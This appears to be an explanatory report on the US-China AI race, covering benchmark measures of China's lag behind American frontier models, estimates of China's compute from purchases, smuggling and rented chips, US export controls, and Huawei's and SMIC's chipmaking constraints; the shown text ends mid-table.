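# What a Chinese-led AI race would look like: constraints, likely paths and strategic consequences

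## What leading in AI means and where China stands

The United States and China build almost all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and American companies have so far held the top position. In a Chinese-led AI race, developers in China would hold that position and the rest of the world would follow them. As of December 2026, most analysts put China about half a year behind. They disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking and how much it matters, partly because they mean different things by "leading".

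The systems in question are mostly large language models, programs that produce text, computer code and other output. What a model can do depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers that the developer sets by training. During training, specialised chips process huge amounts of text and practice tasks and adjust the weights step by step. Running the trained model to answer questions or do work for users also takes chips. Compute means the computing power used for both training and running models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, keep the weights of their frontier models secret and sell access to the models, while most Chinese developers publish their weights. Anyone with enough chips can download, run and alter a model with published weights,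 which is called an open-weight model.

### Three meanings of leading

In most headlines, the leader is the country with the most capable model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) used "lead" in this sense in July, when the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model beat the best from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a web page. The case for caring about this kind of lead depends on future systems. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous newsletter author scaling01, argues that two or three more years on the present trend would produce AI that does months or years of human programming work, and that whoever controls such systems first gains a very large strategic advantage.

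A country can also lead by using AI more widely than others in its factories, offices and public services, whoever invented the models. Economists call this spread "diffusion". The Wire China's *Scoring the AI Race, a Year after the DeepSeek Shock* observed in March 2026 that as AI moves into workplaces, households and phones, the competition is no longer only about the smartest model. Which country leads then depends on the measure. Caixin Global (2026), in a digest of Stanford University's annual AI Index, puts China ahead in robots and research publications, and the United States ahead in private investment and the number of notable models.

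A third way to lead in AI is to supply the technology other countries run on, and China does this well in open-weight models but lags in hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the top open-weight model in late November 2026 was Chinese, and people who want the most capable AI on their own machines usually end up with a Chinese model. China's supply of models also doesn't depend on one company. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. In hardware, the research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. It also estimates that the Chinese chip designer Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute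 in 2026 as its American rival Nvidia. Although Chinese models are popular, China's six leading AI firms together still earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

Arguments about "the race" often switch between these meanings. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, a December 2026 essay, Qian argues that they also substitute inputs for results. For instance, people cite China's electricity generation, about twice that of the United States, as a sign that it will win, although electricity does nothing for AI without the chips to use it. Talent and data can also matter a great deal and still be poor measures of who is ahead.

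### How analysts measure the gap in capability

Analysts usually measure China's position by its lag, the number of months after the best American model reaches a capability level that the best Chinese model does. They measure this on a common scale built from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines a range of benchmarks into one score between 0 and 100, using weights it chooses. By scaling01's count, short programming problems and agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of steps on its own, made up 58% of the weight in July 2026. For this reason, scaling01 sees the score as a measure of everyday usefulness more than of general ability.

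The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses item response theory, a statistical method from exam design. It treats each AI model as a student of unknown ability and each benchmark as a question of unknown difficulty, then estimates the abilities and difficulties that best predict all the recorded scores. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a simple version for its own tests, in which a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)). The chance is one half when ability equals difficulty. The ECI adds a slope for each benchmark, which measures how sharply its scores separate strong models from weak ones. The method accounts for difficulty, works even when only some models have taken a benchmark, and has no upper limit. Epoch AI converts scores into months by finding how long ago the American frontier was level with the best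 Chinese model on a given day, counting scores within one point as equal. Between 2023 and the end of 2025 this lag averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14.

The two indices give very different estimates of Kimi K3's lag, which scaling01 put at 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. The choice of tasks explains much of the difference. K3 was strong at coding, which weighs heavily in the Artificial Analysis index, but on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems included in the ECI, it scored below an OpenAI model released seven months earlier. If the trends continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI. The ECI figure also calls for some caution because scaling01 computed it from early results, some of them Moonshot's own. Its 90% interval spans more than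 four points. The frontier has been rising by 14 points a year in Epoch AI's data, so that interval is equivalent to over three months, nearly as long as the lag itself.

How far a model appears to lag also depends on who picks the tests. On its developer's own benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the flagship of the Hangzhou company DeepSeek, matched American systems that were about two months old. On CAISI's (2026) benchmarks, which were fixed in advance and included unpublished tasks, it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 solved 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 78%. Tuning models to well-known benchmarks is standard across the industry, not just in China, according to *GLM-5.3*, an August 2026 piece in the Interconnects newsletter. Unpublished tests are a better guide to how a model handles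 work its developer did not foresee.

Some widely quoted figures are percentages, which can mislead. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence, which analyses companies for investors, that the best Chinese model trailed by only 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. The figure compares two scores on LiveBench, 81.1 and 83.4. When scores approach 100, a small difference in scores can hide a large difference in error rates. V4 scored 90% on a science test and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, so V4 made two and a half times as many errors. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese, according to the same Bloomberg report.

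Even with a perfect scale, the size of the lag would depend on which dates are compared. All these lags are counted from public release, but American companies sometimes hold a model back. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, a December 2026 analysis, adds two months to the American lead for this reason, based on its author's personal estimate. The lag also measures only the age of the American model that China has matched, which may differ from the time China will take to reach today's frontier. scaling01 projected that K3's developer would match Mythos Preview about eight and a half months after Mythos Preview was announced.

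A single score for general ability also averages over skills in which a model may be stronger or weaker. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers asked models to turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, while the best American models reached it in 20 cases on average. K3 was therefore much further behind the frontier in cyber attack than its place on the general indices suggests.

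### The gap since DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek's claim to have trained it for about $6 million helped wipe almost $600 billion off Nvidia's market value in a day, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Many commentators concluded that China had caught up, but measurements since then show a steadier trend.

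| Date | Chinese model | Measure | Reading | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | ECI | 139; OpenAI's o1-mini (September 2024) had 137 and o1 (December 2024) 143 | Epoch AI |
| December 2025 | Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking | ECI | 145; Google's Gemini 3 Pro had 154 | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's tests | about 8 months behind | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 months behind | scaling01 |
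| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind | scaling01 |
| October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | LiveBench | 3% behind | The Business Times |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis | 47; Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 | Tom's Hardware |

The lag grew during 2025, as American companies released new models faster than Chinese companies could match them, and narrowed in the summer of 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, matched an American model released six months earlier. K3 came out a month later and ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth behind newer American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A ranking taken just after a Chinese release and just before the next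 American one will nearly always overstate China's position.

The November reading is the least favourable to China in some time, though part of the 18-point gap comes from benchmarks Artificial Analysis had recently added, on which Chinese models do worse. One of them measures how often a model makes things up. Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch AI comparison that puts Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, though the nine-month figure is a guess about the effect of new American restrictions.

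Models half a year behind the frontier have become good enough to sell, even though the lag has held steady. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's fortune.

### What Chinese lab leaders expect

The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reported forecasts from three prominent figures in Chinese AI at a summit in Beijing in January 2026. Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, warned that the gap might be widening despite the impression that recent open releases gave. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had become chief AI scientist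 at Tencent, was more hopeful. He thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years and saw the lack of advanced chipmaking machines as the main technical obstacle. Lin and Yao disagree less than it first seems, because catching up is easier than surpassing.

Tang sounded more optimistic by June. Elon Musk had predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, then the most advanced American model, in early 2027, and Tang replied that it "won't take that long", according to Hindustan Times. A projection by scaling01, based on the trend at the time, gave him some support. It put Z.ai at roughly Fable's level by the end of December 2026, with a 90% interval from late October to April 2027. But since then, the US has tightened export controls, making it harder for Chinese firms to rent Nvidia chips abroad, and American labs have campaigned against distillation, the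 training of a model on a stronger model's outputs. Hindustan Times expects both to hurt Chinese labs, especially the smaller ones.

Tang's interests had also changed. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January at a value of $7 billion, and by mid-July it was worth $65 billion, by CAISI's figures. Expressing confidence helps support that valuation. His January warning, issued the week of the listing, is more credible because it went against his company's immediate interest, although a lab that wants more chips also has reason to emphasize its shortage.

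### Who writes on the question

American AI companies are among the most vocal participants in this debate. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that democracies can slow AI development only as much as their lead allows, so they should keep that lead as large as possible. This implies tighter chip controls and a stop to distillation, which would also hold back Anthropic's cheaper competitors. Nvidia has the opposite commercial interest because it earns money on every chip it is allowed to sell to China.

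Governments also take part. CAISI publishes its methods in unusual detail, but its parent agency, NIST, describes it as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October story in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, opened with the 3% figure and called it the lowest on record.

Many think tanks and forecasters promote a policy, though most have no product to sell. The Institute for Progress in Washington has estimated how much distillation helps China, and the AI Futures Project has set out how the United States might slow down. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, says its presenter favours making AI safe before building more powerful systems, even if that means moving more slowly. That position is easier to defend if the United States has a comfortable lead. China scholars such as Qian, who works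 at the research organisation GovAI, and Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University tend to pay more attention to what Chinese firms and officials do, but they interpret the gap between the two countries differently. Sacks calls it "narrow and fragile", while Qian thinks Americans are more anxious about it than the evidence justifies. Newsletter and forum authors often do the most detailed calculations, but have no editor or reviewer to check them.

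These writers rely on one another more than the number of articles suggests. ChinaTalk takes its starting figure from Epoch AI, and Tom's Hardware also quotes Epoch AI, so the familiar "six to seven months" is closer to one repeated measurement than to several that agree. The main separate check is CAISI's own set of tests, which gave eight months for V4 and six for GLM-5.2.

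## How much AI computing power China can use

The United States has tried harder to keep computing power from China than any other AI input. No official count covers both the chips inside China and those its companies rent abroad, so analysts estimate the total from company accounts, court cases and press reports. They disagree about how much of the supply Chinese companies rent and how much they smuggle in. The split matters for policy because the United States can cut off rented chips far more easily than chips already in China.

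### The H100-equivalent

Adding up chips of different makes requires a common unit. Most analysts use the H100-equivalent, named after a chip that Nvidia first shipped in 2022. They divide a chip's peak speed at 8-bit operations (arithmetic on eight-digit binary numbers) by the H100's. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, and Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.77.

The unit measures only arithmetic. Processors also have to fetch data from memory, and in training thousands of them have to exchange results, so slow memory or slow connections leave them idle. Software also affects how much of the peak speed a developer gets.

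Measuring China's computing power in H100-equivalents can be misleading, as Nvidia's H20 shows. Nvidia designed the chip for China with about 15% of the arithmetic speed of its H200 but a very fast connection to memory, which matters a great deal for answering users. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article by Aqib Zakaria, describes the H20 as arguably better than the H100 at that job. Yet the 1.5 million H20s that China bought count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. The unit may overstate the performance of Chinese chips, because outsiders have not established whether Huawei's hardware and software perform as advertised. A total in H100-equivalents therefore probably understates how many users China can serve and may overstate how much training it can do.

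### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

Export controls are US and allied rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips, memory and chipmaking tools to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the US rules. Its October 2022 rule restricted chips based on their arithmetic speed and how fast they connect to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had roughly the same arithmetic speed as the restricted chips but slower connections. Chinese customers legally bought almost 240,000 of them in a year.

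A second rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), closed that gap from November 2023. BIS replaced connection speed as a criterion with performance density, a chip's computing power relative to its area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). It also required licences for exports to 43 countries, to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. Nvidia then developed the H20 and sold it until April 2025, when the US government began to require a licence for it too. BIS had also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor in most advanced AI chips, in December 2024.

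Policy has since been less consistent. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In December President Trump said he would let China buy the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. The following January, BIS said in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would consider licence applications case by case.

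Throughout this period, Chinese companies could rent the advanced chips they could not buy. The 2023 rule barred exports of these chips to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, the rule did not expressly mention selling the use of the chips as a service, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became leading importers of AI chips. BIS had advised that a company providing computing capacity exports nothing to the user. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), BIS warned in May 2025 that training models for Chinese companies in data centres that rent out these chips could be a sign of military use, but it did not ban the practice.

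A November 2026 rule finally addressed remote access, the renting of chips in data centres outside China over the internet. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting computing power in other countries. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this limit equals about 750 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

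The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now also need a licence, unless the buyer is American. Commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social networks show their users, are exempt.

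The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS now claims that its 2023 rule always prohibited these rentals, which contradicts its earlier advice. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had also supported a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers. Both facts could help a company challenge the rule in court.

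### Where China's compute comes from

Zakaria's count for ChinaTalk remains the most detailed public breakdown. He estimated four sources separately and added them up.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sellers' public accounts |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | Court cases, press reports and a simulation |
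| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Company reports |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Known data-centre projects and a simulation |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

Epoch AI estimates the world's total at about 20 million, so China could use around 14% of it. Without the rented chips, China's share falls to 9%, close to the 10% of AI compute sold since 2022 that Epoch AI estimates has ended up in China.

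Legal purchases are the most reliable part of the count because the sellers are public companies. H20s make up almost half of the legally purchased compute and H800s a quarter. Among Chinese-made chips, two Huawei models account for more than three quarters of the compute. Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head comes next, with 470,000 chips that together provide only as much compute as 70,500 H100s.

For 2024, Zakaria used an estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and treated them all as H100-class. For 2025, he ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which calculated the total 200,000 times, each time with random values for uncertain inputs such as the number of chips in a reported case. The median total was 312,000 H100-equivalents. It had been 240,000 before news broke of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro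 to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. That one criminal case raised the estimate by 30%, and another could change it as much.

He estimated remote access the same way, giving a range for each known project and then scaling up the result to allow for undiscovered rentals. The largest known project is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses with the American cloud company Oracle. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would give a figure. Cassia King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents and describes the lower end as more likely.

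Individual rental deals can be large. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, describes a $1.2 billion contract that gives Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. Those chips have the computing power of about 37,500 H100s, more than half the total T-Head had sold by the time of Zakaria's count. Zakaria doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. However, the Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. Most of the data traffic in a training run passes between chips in the same building, so distance from China should matter little.

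### Checking the total against demand

In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimated the same total from the work that China's chips do. He first calculated that running AI for users, including chatbots, business software, video generation and surveillance, would take 237,000 H100-equivalents working around the clock. He estimated that chips serving users are busy only about 55% of the time, so China would need 431,000 H100-equivalents for this work.

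For training, Corvino started from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and raised the figure by half because he assumed that Chinese labs under-report. He used this to estimate that all of China's labs together use 298 million chip-hours a year. He assumed that a training chip works about 2,336 hours a year, which implies 128,000 chips. The two groups total roughly 558,000 chips. He also assumed that only 20% of the chips China has acquired are in use at any moment, since others are in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve. This implies that China has acquired about 2.8 million chips.

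Corvino and Zakaria did not share their numbers until both had finished, but the match between their estimates is still only weak evidence that they are right. Corvino's last step assumes that 20% of the chips are in use, which multiplies his earlier figure of 558,000 by five. If 10% were in use, the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. He also seems to count some idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips waiting for requests. Applying the 20% only to the 237,000 chips serving users and the 128,000 in training would give about 1.8 million. Zakaria is confident in his own estimate only to within a factor of ten.

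### Estimates of smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate of smuggling, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods, one of which tracks chips diverted from legitimate sales channels. For this method, Epoch AI collected indictments and press reports covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. It reduced that figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gave an estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

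Nearly 90% of the starting figure comes from the Supermicro prosecution and a case involving Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Missing chips may not have reached China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's did.

The other method multiplies the number of sellers journalists have found in China by the amount each is likely to sell, which gave 700,000. Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate channel and reach a buyer, so the two methods should produce similar estimates, and their ranges do overlap widely.

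Epoch AI's estimate is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because it assumes a more powerful mix of chips. Its count of smuggled chips is 23% higher (466,000 against 378,000), but Epoch AI assumes that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were B200s or the similar B300s, which raises the difference in H100-equivalents to 47%. ChinaTalk's figure for 2024 is also probably too high, because CNAS assumed that about a third of the smuggled chips were older and much slower A100s. Epoch AI converts CNAS's estimate to 103,000 H100-equivalents rather than 140,000.

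The Institute for Progress attributes nearly a quarter of China's supply to remote access and a fifth to smuggling, according to Hindustan Times. ChinaTalk puts the shares at 36% and 16%. A lower estimate of remote access could explain most of the difference. If King's figure of 670,000 replaced ChinaTalk's figure for rented chips, the shares would be 27% and 18%. Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute isn't comparable with either because it excludes rented chips.

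### What Washington can cut off

China would lose its rented compute as soon as the providers stopped supplying it. Losing all of it would cut the compute available to China from 2.8 million to 1.8 million H100-equivalents on ChinaTalk's figures, and by nearly a quarter on the Institute for Progress's. The owners would still have the chips and could rent them to American developers, which would further widen the gap between the United States and China.

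At the 2025 rate of smuggling, a completely effective crackdown would deny China between 312,000 and 480,000 H100-equivalents a year, depending on the estimate, but the chips already in the country would keep running. Nvidia does not service smuggled clusters, but their chips could still take years to wear out. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it had deployed technology to track the location of its chips, which should make future smuggling harder.

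Chinese companies will probably lose only part of their rented compute. Many have reserved capacity for five to seven years, so data centres have a strong financial reason to apply for licences or contest the rule. Owners who don't plan to buy more American chips also have little reason to fear future export restrictions. But data centres that comply will leave their Chinese customers very little compute. Tencent's contract in Japan is about 50 times the limit, and 750 H100s would need about five months to repeat the training run that DeepSeek disclosed for V3, a model from late 2024. Nvidia's own policy was far looser. Earlier in November, the company told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*.

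### How Chinese companies have responded

Two of China's largest technology companies have warned of shortages. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would come later. His warning is fairly credible, since companies rarely tell investors that a product will be late without good reason. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that its compute shortage could worsen over the next two years. Alibaba will increasingly train its Qwen models on T-Head's chips. In June, five months before the rule, Tang Jie of Z.ai made his confident forecast about catching up, so it is weak evidence of how his company expects to cope now.

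Smaller labs such as Z.ai, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot are more exposed. They don't make a profit and need a steady flow of new models to raise money. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have other income, and Hindustan Times reports that they are believed to hold large stocks of advanced Nvidia chips. They also get priority for the best Chinese-made chips.

Legal imports could have made up much of the loss. Forecasts from early 2026 had H200s supplying more than half of the compute China would acquire that year, on the assumption that American permission was the main obstacle. ChinaTalk left pending H200 orders out of its count but noted that they could greatly enlarge the total. At about one H100-equivalent each, 460,000 H200s would have doubled China's stock of legally imported compute. But Beijing effectively blocked the imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips. According to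 Epoch AI, it had also restricted H20 imports after Washington lifted its own restrictions in July 2025. China's supply now depends on decisions by both governments, which makes it harder to forecast.

Some workarounds remain. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a Chinese consultancy, told Hindustan Times that middlemen might lease computing power in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan. The new rule covers access through intermediaries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), and BIS expects exporters to keep records of how data centres check who owns their customers. How much computing power Chinese companies get this way will depend on how well those checks work. A large number of H200s are also reportedly in Hong Kong, which American export controls treat as part of China, so whether the chips reach the mainland depends mainly on Beijing.

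## Whether China can make enough AI chips

As foreign chips become harder to import and rent, Chinese AI companies will depend more on chips from Chinese factories. Those factories lack the best machines for printing chips and produce little of the advanced memory that AI chips need. Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will probably produce at most 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Analysts broadly agree on that figure, but not on which shortage holds China back most or how soon it will ease.

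### From design to finished chip

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon called dies. Logic dies do the arithmetic, and stacks of memory next to them supply the data. China has many companies that can design logic dies but few factories that can make them. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, argue that limited capacity at Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading foundry, is a more immediate constraint than design. A foundry makes chips to other firms' designs. Nvidia uses the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, but US rules bar TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers.

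Foundries print circuits by projecting patterns of light onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. Light with a shorter wavelength can print smaller transistors, so more of them fit in the same area. The most advanced processes use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML has built the machines for it. Export controls keep those machines out of China, so SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet machines and prints the finest patterns in several passes, which is slower, costs more and makes errors more likely. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC's transistor density to stay about twice SMIC's through 2030.

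China is trying to develop its own EUV machines. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex exhibited a prototype of the light source for one and promised a commercial version in three to five years. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the company claims an output of just over 15 watts. Early machines in ASML's NXE:3400 series had 125 to 150 watts, which was still far too little for mass production. Langdao Silex also seems to measure its output at the point where the light is produced, before some of it is lost at the collecting mirrors. The company did not switch the device on at the exhibition.

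Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that experts doubt China can build a workable EUV machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, told Jo that China attracted attention a few years ago with an older type of lithography machine, but that he has yet to hear of a factory using it for mass production. He suspects that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade the United States that its controls are pointless.

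Yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work, falls steeply as dies get larger. Defects occur more or less evenly across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. If a process leaves D defects per square millimetre, a die of A square millimetres has a probability of e^(−D × A) of containing none. In an example from Epoch AI, a process that yields 70% on a phone processor of 137 square millimetres would yield only 12% on a die of 800 square millimetres, close to the largest that fits in one exposure. A poor process lowers yields most for AI chips because their logic dies are so large. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts SMIC's yields at below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC.

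Huawei has responded by shrinking its dies. Its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the new Ascend 950 has two of about 400. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, this would raise the yield from 18% to 35%, so each wafer would provide about twice as much working silicon. But the new chip is weaker, with about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, compared with about three quarters for the 910C. Huawei could use larger dies in 2025 because many of them came from TSMC. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, says Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. SemiAnalysis expected this stock to run out by mid-2026.

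Memory is an even greater problem. Manufacturers make HBM by stacking memory dies and connecting them vertically, which China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is still learning to do reliably. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relays a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, is usable, compared with about 70% at the South Korean market leader, SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's memory also performed more like the previous generation.

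Chinese companies had prepared for the shortage by stockpiling foreign HBM. They acquired about 13 million stacks, according to Patel and colleagues, including 7 million that Samsung shipped in the month after the US announced controls in December 2024 and before it enforced them. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. In September, Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50% as memory became more expensive.

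The next step is packaging, which joins the logic dies and memory on a base with very dense wiring. China does relatively well here, because foreign chip companies have outsourced packaging to firms such as JCET and Tongfu for decades. But Huawei plans to quadruple the performance of its chips between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, while SMIC's process will become only about 20% denser, so most of the improvement will have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Larger packages are harder to assemble, and one failure can waste all the good parts inside.

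Finally, developers need software to run their models on the chip. Nvidia has refined its CUDA software for more than 15 years, while developers often describe Huawei's equivalent, CANN, as unstable and poorly documented. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. In DeepSeek's tests, the 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance, well below what its specifications suggest. CANN could improve quickly as more Chinese labs use it and report its faults, though many still prefer Nvidia chips when they can get them.

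### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

A company's output of AI compute is the number of chips it makes multiplied by their average performance. The comparison below uses Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Average H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 |
| Total H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each is six to seven times as powerful, so the total computing power of Huawei's chips is just under 4% of Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, that figure reaches only 6%.

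Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, all Ascend 950DTs, use Chinese HBM. Another 80,000 950DTs use smuggled memory, and 430,000 910Cs use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. The remaining 750,000 are Ascend 950PRs, which Epoch AI believes use a slower and more plentiful kind of memory. Huawei intends the 950PR for reading a user's text before the model answers, which takes a lot of arithmetic but less memory traffic than writing the answer.

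Epoch AI thinks the 950PR doesn't use HBM, partly because a purported photograph of the chip shows memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM. But Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* lists 112 gigabytes of HBM in a Huawei product based on the chip, and notes that Huawei doesn't say who makes its memory. If the 950PR contains HBM, Huawei has a larger supply of it than Epoch AI assumes.

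*China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025) reached a similar result. It estimated that Huawei would produce under 3% of Nvidia's compute in 2026 if it made a million chips, and 4% if it made 2 million. McGuire argues for keeping export controls, so he has reason to stress Huawei's weakness, but his 4% estimate assumed more chips than Epoch AI now does. His estimates and Epoch AI's are not fully independent, because both rely on Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans for chip performance.

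### What limits Huawei through 2030

As long as HBM is the scarcest component, the total compute a company can produce depends on how much usable HBM it has and how much compute it gets from each gigabyte. Epoch AI compares Nvidia and Huawei on both, counting only Huawei chips with Chinese-made HBM.

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
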